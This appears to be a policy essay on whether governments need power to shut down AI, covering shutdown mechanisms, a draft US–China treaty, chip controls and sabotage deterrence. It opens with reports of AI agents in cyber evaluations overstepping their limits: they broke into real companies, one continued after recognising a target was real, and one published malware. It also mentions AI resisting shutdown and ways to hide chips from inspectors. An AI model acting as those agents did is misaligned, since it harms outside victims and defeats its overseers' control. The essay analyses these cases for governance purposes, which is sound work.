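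The models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. An unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped of its own accord when it concluded that the target was real.

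The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic discovered them only after starting its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after the harm had occurred. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything either. If someone had read the records in April, Anthropic could have stopped testing and prevented the later breaches. Limiting the spread of the malicious package would have required a response within minutes. The registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, probably faster than any official could have issued an order.

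The Australian government also learned only months later that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine when it entered the portal on 18 June. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that it accessed internal files but no individual medical data. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified the responsible agency through a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It told the government it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

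Stopping the agent during the break-in would have limited the harm, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in then. By August, a shutdown could only have prevented another breach. A prompt warning would have helped Australia more, because the agency could have fixed the vulnerability sooner. The case also weakens the claim that a failure harms the leading country first, since the victim was an American ally with no direct way to stop an agent that OpenAI was running.

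### Whether the incidents justify a government power

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The companies reported no deaths, and OpenAI said that the July incident did not affect its customers' data. Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher who took part in METR's investigation, wrote in a summary of it that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked this behaviour.

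Such cases don't show that a disaster is likely, but the damage was limited partly by what the agents were trying to do. An agent with administrator access to another company's servers could have deleted data or disabled services if that had helped with its task. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

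OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable capabilities. If the prediction is right, such attacks will probably become more common, and a shutdown power over American companies would protect against a smaller share of them.

The best argument against a government shutdown power is that companies can stop their own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so without a government order, and both later paused other work. No company in these cases refused to stop a system that it knew was attacking an outside organisation. The incidents therefore support closer monitoring and faster reporting more than they support a power to compel companies to stop.

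*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an older post by the campaign group ControlAI, gives two reasons why company switches are not enough. A government might need to stop several companies at once, which none of these incidents required. And someone who notices a fault in another company's system may take hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

Hugging Face had a version of this second problem when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had detected and contained the intrusion and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, did not know that they had attacked anyone. If both companies had reported promptly to a government office, that office might have made the connection a few days earlier, perhaps before agents gained administrator access to part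 of OpenAI's network on 19 July.

Even a willing company may struggle to shut down everything it needs to. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July and reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July. It then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. ControlAI suggests practising by turning off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. Such drills might reveal weaknesses in public services, but they would miss research models like the one that led the July attack unless they also covered internal systems.

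A sufficiently capable AI system might resist shutdown, which would make a state's shutdown capability least reliable against the most dangerous systems but leave it useful against weaker ones.

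## The case for a shutdown capability shared between states

An American shutdown capability cannot stop a Chinese model, so some researchers value national capabilities mainly as parts of a joint one. If Washington proposed a joint halt to Beijing, Chinese officials would want proof that the US government could make American companies comply, and Washington would want the same proof from Beijing. Each government would therefore need its own shutdown capability before it could make a credible promise to halt. They may need to start building before a crisis, because the work may take years and a crisis might leave only weeks.

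### The difference between an off switch and a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, recommend preparing for a joint halt well before anyone decides on one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and think superintelligence built in the near future would probably cause human extinction. Their "Off Switch" consists of the technology, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, would need to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. The "Halt" is the global moratorium itself, which could last for decades.

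Barnett and Scher want a Halt eventually, but for now they ask governments only to preserve the option. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched could still agree to that, because the monitoring involved would also help against terrorists who use AI to develop weapons. The Off Switch would also let governments stop some kinds of AI work and not others, for months or for years.

The smallest version they consider would work only inside the United States. If the American lead were large enough, the United States could halt first and use the time to negotiate. Halting even though this put it at a disadvantage would also show China that it took the danger seriously. But they do not expect a halt by one country to last, and if the lead were small, China would have to stop at the same time.

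Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other futures and rate the dangers of each. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop, then stop together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI everywhere | High | Low | High | High |
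| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | States hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They reject the national project because the United States would have to succeed at too many difficult things: keeping its lead, avoiding a war, controlling the superintelligence and turning it into lasting power over other countries. If regulation is light, they expect foreign spies to steal powerful models. Threats of sabotage restrain rivals only as long as each can see and reach the other's projects.

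The ratings are judgements that depend heavily on MIRI's pessimism about control. Someone who expected engineers to keep control of a superintelligence would give the national project a much better score on loss of control, though not necessarily on war. The top row also seems to describe a halt that works, since Barnett and Scher count the difficulty of arranging one as a separate drawback. If one side secretly broke the halt, the risk would no longer be low.

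### A draft treaty

In 2025 the Off Switch had no detailed design. Later that year Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, published much of the missing design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the full text of a possible treaty. They describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran inspections and adjusted the limits. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join, partly because only members could buy AI chips. Formal membership would be difficult for Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, because China regards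 it as Chinese territory. They suggest that Taiwan instead declare itself bound by the agreement, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. For models that already exist, further training is illegal above 10²³.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
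- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

The ban's threshold would be lower than the amount of computation used to train good models from 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running the models they already had, so a hospital would not lose its AI service when the treaty took effect.

Members would also have 120 days to find every group of AI chips more powerful than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s and register it at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a legal, unmonitored set of chips could train a small model but would need years to train a forbidden one.

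These limits would not stay effective for long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today would need only 10²² a little over four years from now, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

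Restricting research is the most drastic part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They hope to enforce it by tracking the people who could do the research, and estimate that about 5,000 of them work at the leading companies. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor where they work. This seems workable for big projects but much less so for a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

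### How each side would check on the other

Inspectors would have to determine whether the declared chips are doing what their owners claim and whether there are other chips that nobody has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could help with both.

| Method | How it works | What could escape it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Work on chips with hidden flaws, or on older chips without secure features |
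| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Disguised work, until researchers can reliably recognise it |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate how much computing a site has done, and rerun samples of the declared work to see if the total adds up | Fake code and data designed to pass the reruns |
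| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A project with few, loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Well-hidden work; other states may also be unable to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually provide separate evidence, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. The last three could start soon. The technical methods need much more development, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them before that work is done. Scher and colleagues think two to five years is the most relevant estimate for developing secure controls built into chips. A treaty signed now would therefore need inspectors in the data centres.

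It is easier to check that nobody is training a new model than what an existing one is doing. Training currently requires faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could slow the connections and leave the model in service. But they would also have to make sure the model was not doing forbidden AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not good enough at such research for this to matter much, but newer models may be. Where inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, which is simple to verify but expensive.

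Inspectors can use taps and sensors only at data centres they know about. Scher and colleagues think a state could hardly hide 100,000 H100s, because of the building and electricity they need, and that intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

On their figures, 1,000 hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, so a state could break the treaty with little risk of discovery. But a training run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than three years, so a state would be slow to build a far more powerful model in secret unless it also found better methods. Small hidden sites might also work together. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), progress in distributed training could make small clusters useful for large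 runs.

The draft's inspection rules have a weakness. A member that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours, but the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus. While the United States and China are the council's only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other side could still act on its own intelligence, but a treaty between two states that distrust each other should probably not give them this veto.

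### A capable state that stays outside

China might refuse to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a club of American allies without China as the likelier form of an international AI agency. The club would attract members by offering access to restricted chips. It could stop AI work from moving between its members, but it could not stop China, America's closest rival, from continuing to build.

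In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are for matching existing models. Nobody knows how much longer an outsider would need to build superintelligence.

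The members could slow the outsider down. Under the draft treaty they would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines for making them, and would control its supply of other advanced chips. They could also stop renting it computing power or letting it use their models. Most countries would find this crippling, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. China is the hardest country to restrict this way, since it already makes some capable AI chips.

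An outsider would also have no newer models from the members to copy, although it could still use models they had already released. If all this failed, the draft would allow sabotage or military force as a last resort. Some strategists prefer these methods to an agreement.

If an outsider is two years behind and these measures halve its speed, it needs four years to reach the level at which the members stopped. If it is six months behind, it needs only one. A one-year halt could still be worthwhile if the members used it to repair a known flaw or to negotiate with the outsider, but it would be far too short for the decades of safety research that MIRI has in mind.

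The members would have to decide what to do before the outsider caught up, because restarting their own programmes would take time. Keeping chips and trained staff ready would shorten the delay, but it would also make it easier for a member to leave the treaty and race ahead. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this, partly to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

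To discourage members from leaving, the draft treaty requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of chips. A state that had decided to race might not comply. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option that they left out of the draft, in which the United States and China install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's AI chips. This would literally be a shared shutdown capability, but it is hard to imagine either military accepting it, since the rival could also use the switch at the start of a war.

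### Smaller agreements

States could begin with something less ambitious. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a series of agreements that starts with bans on narrow dangerous uses of AI and builds up to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The early agreements require less trust. Two governments can promise not to use AI for a particular kind of attack without opening their data centres to inspection, but a speed limit requires someone to measure how fast the other side's AI is improving.

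A country gains less by cheating on a speed limit than by cheating on a halt. If two countries agree to go at half speed and one secretly goes at full speed, it gains six months of progress on the other in a year, compared with twelve if both had agreed to stop. But inspectors would find cheating on a speed limit harder to recognise, because training would be legal and they would have to tell fast progress from slow.

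Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route. It starts with joint declarations and bans on certain uses, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits on training come only after that. The 2026 talks between the United States and China have produced some of the early steps.

President Xi visited Washington in late September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the talks cover only systems beyond human ability. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According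 to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both points and said it respected the American wording.

The channel could be useful even to a country that stops alone. If an American company found a dangerous flaw that Chinese models might share, the US government could use the channel to warn China the same day. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

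Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He added that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. VOA, the American broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, describes a broader agreement on guardrails, but the term could mean almost anything. Bessent was more specific in November when he said he expected officials to exchange methods for testing models before release, but this was not a commitment.

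The reported agreements do not oblige the United States or China to end a training run, switch off a model or admit an inspector. A commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions would restrict how armies use AI but still let both countries build more capable systems.

### Whether states would give up something they think they need to survive

Sceptics doubt that a real halt will ever happen, because they think governments will not restrain a technology they connect with national survival. Public statements from 2026 support this view. Two days before the Washington summit, Trump told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). After the summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on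 brakes" and suspected others of wanting to stop its progress because it was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Xi sounds more willing. He told Trump in Washington that AI should stay "always under human control". But a trailing country has an obvious interest in slowing the leader, and Baker and colleagues describe the Chinese government retreating from tougher safety proposals amid arguments that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security.

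Scher and colleagues reply that survival is the best reason to stop. If superintelligence would kill everyone, no country gains by building it first, and each should want the others to hold back. They accept that neither government believed this in 2025. Their argument therefore works only if leaders change their minds, and a president who calls the danger a hoax is far from doing so.

A frightening event might make rival states more willing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rival governments cooperated quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes with military AI would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". A crisis could also have the opposite effect. If a Chinese system attacked American hospitals, many Americans would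 probably want to race harder.

Some governments might be willing to stop but afraid that the other side would cheat, a situation Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Inspections could give both sides the confidence to hold back, but they would do little for a government that would rather win the race than have both sides stop.

The sceptics' argument also applies, though less strongly, to building a joint switch before anyone has decided to use it. Inspectors would have to enter data centres, and testing the methods would show a rival how some of them work. Trump said after the September summit, "I'm not looking to open it up."

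A country can build much of its own half of a shared shutdown capability without giving foreigners access to anything. Scher and colleagues say governments could start on several measures now, including tracking where AI chips are, developing secure controls for them and training people in verification. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would not give officials the inventory of chips they would need to halt AI training across the country, or to prove to China that they had done so.

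## The case for reaching a rival's AI through chips, cloud services or sabotage

Chinese AI still depends partly on foreign chips and machines, and on computing rented abroad. Some strategists think the United States could use this dependence to slow or stop Chinese AI without waiting for Beijing to agree to a joint halt. It could also threaten sabotage, which works even against a country that buys nothing from abroad. The speeds in the table are approximate.

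| Route | What it could stop | How quickly | What it cannot reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing to sell or service chips and chip-making machines | Growth in the rival's computing | Months to years | Chips already delivered; chips the rival makes itself |
| Disabling exported chips remotely | All work on those chips | Minutes or hours, if the chips have the feature | Chips without the feature; the rival's own chips |
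| Cutting off rented computing | Work in data centres abroad | Minutes, once the operator is willing or under orders | Data centres in the rival's territory |
| Sabotage | A particular project | Hours to weeks, after long preparation | Hidden sites; copies of the model kept elsewhere |

None of these routes can withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 model in April 2026, and copies may now be anywhere. Since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, even a large cut in China's computing power would leave V4 in use.

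### Cutting off supply

American controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. The original rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency.

An earlier restriction, on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, may matter more. These machines print the smallest circuit patterns on silicon. The United States has blocked their export to China since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was concerned that one had reached China anyway. ASML replied that it knew the location of all 340 machines it had ever made and that none was in China. Lutnick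 has published no evidence. Many industry experts think a whole machine is very unlikely to have reached China, though some think components might have.

China can still buy ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes AI chips for Huawei without EUV. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would also restrict sales of DUV machines. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, after which the United States would act alone by claiming authority over foreign goods that contain American technology.

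Supply controls work slowly. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and imports another 500,000 every year. If its suppliers stop selling, it will have a million chips after a year instead of 1.5 million, and it can still use all of them in one training run. A ban that begins during an emergency will therefore do almost nothing to end the emergency, although over several years it may limit how large a model the country can train.

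Refusing to service chipmaking machines affects equipment a rival already has, so it comes closer to a shutdown switch. But factories keep spare parts and employ their own engineers, so their output would probably decline over months. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. By December, Congress had softened the bill to require American permission for this work, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A president could still refuse permission in a crisis, so the softer version keeps most of the ban's power but delays its use.

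The United States also needs other countries to cooperate. China accounted for 14% of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026, and Dutch officials have lobbied hard against the bill, according to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026).

### Cutting off rented computing

The rental gap that worried Bessent had existed for several years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

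On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed BIS to write the rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

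The rule also covers some chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data centre starts renting installed chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner must get permission (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators who were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The law creates this delay, since an operator could close an account in minutes. An emergency version of the rule would need a way to order immediate disconnection.

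The threshold rules out the largest training runs but not all serious work. On the figures Scher and colleagues use, 750 H100s running at full speed would need about seven weeks to match the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A company might also try to use several shell companies, each renting just under the threshold, although the rule counts linked data centres together and operators are expected to check who owns their customers.

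A court could still strike the rule down. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing was not an export, and had asked Congress for more authority. The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress was considering in December, has remote-access provisions that might settle the question. It would also ban selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

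### Finding exported chips and switching them off

The United States has to know where exported chips are before it can stop their misuse. In March 2026, American prosecutors alleged that an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that smugglers diverted about $510 million worth of them to China in a few weeks of 2025. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) adds that the smugglers are accused of using replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

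The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to have a way to show whether the chips had been diverted to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March. That version does not require location tracking or a way to disable chips remotely, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could accept inspections or company statements instead. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. None of the three was law yet.

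Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text gives the department up to a year to act and calls only for "periodic" inspections. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, argues that inspectors should arrive unannounced, as they do at nuclear sites, because smugglers could otherwise move incriminating equipment first. The allegations about replica servers suggest that this worry is reasonable and that inspectors would need to test the machines as well as count them.

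A chip can also report its own location. A server in a known place sends it a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, estimate that timing signals from several places could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country.

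In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account became more believable on 30 November, when the company said it would require foreign "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips were. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. For comparison,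 Nvidia reportedly sold about a million H20s, a single model, in 2024.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reads data from a chip but cannot control it, as Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. If Nvidia found one of its chips in a forbidden place, it could tell the government but could not disable the chip.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want chips to have an operating licence like the one CNAS proposed, and also to disable themselves if they cross a forbidden border or detect tampering. They think manufacturers could add many of these features to existing chips by updating the firmware, the software closest to the hardware. That might work for a cooperative data centre in Singapore, but a smuggler in China would have no reason to install the update, so the method would mostly help with chips that had the feature when they were sold.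 Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it would reduce the number of working smuggled chips without eliminating them.

In August 2025, Nvidia published a statement saying that its chips have no kill switch and shouldn't have one, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit it. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Beijing has since blocked or discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia products because of security worries, according to MEXC's *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*. Nvidia has therefore already lost sales over a switch that apparently doesn't exist, which supports Castro's point about distrust.

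In May 2024, Bloomberg's sources said that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invaded, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. ASML regularly services and updates its EUV machines, and the sources said it could force one to shut down remotely as part of that work, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. A shutdown could keep an invader from using captured factories, but it would not stop any factory in mainland China, where ASML says there are no EUV machines. Bloomberg's sources did not address whether ASML could also disable the older DUV machines it has sold there.

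In late 2026, the United States could restrict chip sales and rentals and was learning to track chips, but there was no public evidence that it could switch off chips in China.

### Whether leverage shrinks with use

A country that fears losing its foreign supply has a reason to build its own. Once it has, the threat to cut it off loses much of its value. Critics of export controls say this is happening in China, and a lot of evidence supports them.

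Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). It aimed to make about 750,000 of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, that year. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips and runs its own service on them, whereas 18 months earlier Nvidia supplied most of the AI chips in Chinese cloud services. Analysts project that Chinese chips will take over nearly all of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

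China is also replacing the machines with its own. CNews reports that the country has started producing DUV machines, with plans for five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers.

Huawei says, without giving figures, that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but its rotating chairman admits that a single Ascend chip is less powerful than Nvidia's best, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together. It has no plans to export large numbers because it cannot meet demand at home. SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does, and a prototype EUV machine may be years away from reliable production.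 Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, are sceptical that China can solve this problem simply by copying.

China still buys some chips from Nvidia. Eastland reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell to zero.

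It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022, and Beijing has pushed companies to use them. When the United States permitted sales of the H200, customs disputes and American conditions on its use held up deliveries while Chinese officials recommended domestic chips, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*. I think the controls sped up a programme that China would have pursued anyway.

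This erosion can happen even if no one uses the leverage. According to CNews, even the prospect of tighter rules on ASML spurs China's own machine builders. A threat to cut off a rival's supplies gives the rival time to prepare, whereas a domestic kill switch loses little value when it goes unused.

The best time to use supply controls therefore depends on when the danger will come. If it is two or three years away, it makes sense to restrict supply now, while China still struggles to replace it. If it is ten years away, early restrictions may leave the United States with little to withhold by then. A remote switch in exported chips would be even harder to use well, because no rival would buy such chips again after the first large shutdown.

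### Sabotage as a deterrent

Sabotage would still be possible even if China made all its own chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, because the rival would either lose control of its system and endanger everyone or keep control and gain power over everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and hope the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. Katzke and Futerman also expect such attacks but treat them as a reason not to race.

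Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, neither country tries to build a dominant AI because the other would sabotage the project before it was finished. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur who waits until a superintelligence exists may be too late. MAIM therefore depends much more on knowing how far the rival's project has progressed.

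Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, from the mildest action to the most severe:

1. Spies read an AI developer's messages and get into its staff's devices and buildings.
2. Covert saboteurs steal model weights, degrade training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or power plants.
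5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

They think the standoff could be stable under certain conditions. Each side must know the other is ready to sabotage its AI projects, and both must understand the ladder of escalation, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Data centres should be far from cities and stay vulnerable to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable to each other's missiles by agreeing in 1972 to limit their defences. Governments need inspections or good intelligence to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also need to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which threats might not deter.

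MAIM is usually discussed as a restraint on the leading country, so today it would mostly restrain the United States. If the United States halted and China carried on, American officials would instead have to decide whether to attack Chinese data centres.

### Whether sabotage would work

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collects the main arguments on both sides. Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China considers sabotage, and splits the theory into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. If both happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a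 world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

These figures are one analyst's guesses, and small changes to them shift the result considerably. Raising each by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Even 39% is much too low to support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that MAIM is already the default.

A government can see a rival's large data centre from space, but not an improvement in its training methods. Delaney notes that a sudden breakthrough might surprise the government watching for it, and that even good spies may not understand what a new system will make possible. There is also no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so a country could enlarge its training runs gradually without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act.

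Defenders answer that AI companies are easy to spy on. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to penetrate most of them. Delaney adds that progress will probably be gradual enough to notice, and that uncertainty can deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly what a jet must do before NATO shoots it down, so it is more cautious. This seems right for large projects but is less reassuring about a small hidden one, which would be harder to detect than a jet on radar.

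Developers save copies of a model during training, so crashing a run may delay them by only a few days. Sabotage that quietly corrupts the model could do more harm, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide it. But hidden sabotage is a poor deterrent, since a developer who blames a software bug doesn't learn that anyone objected to the project.

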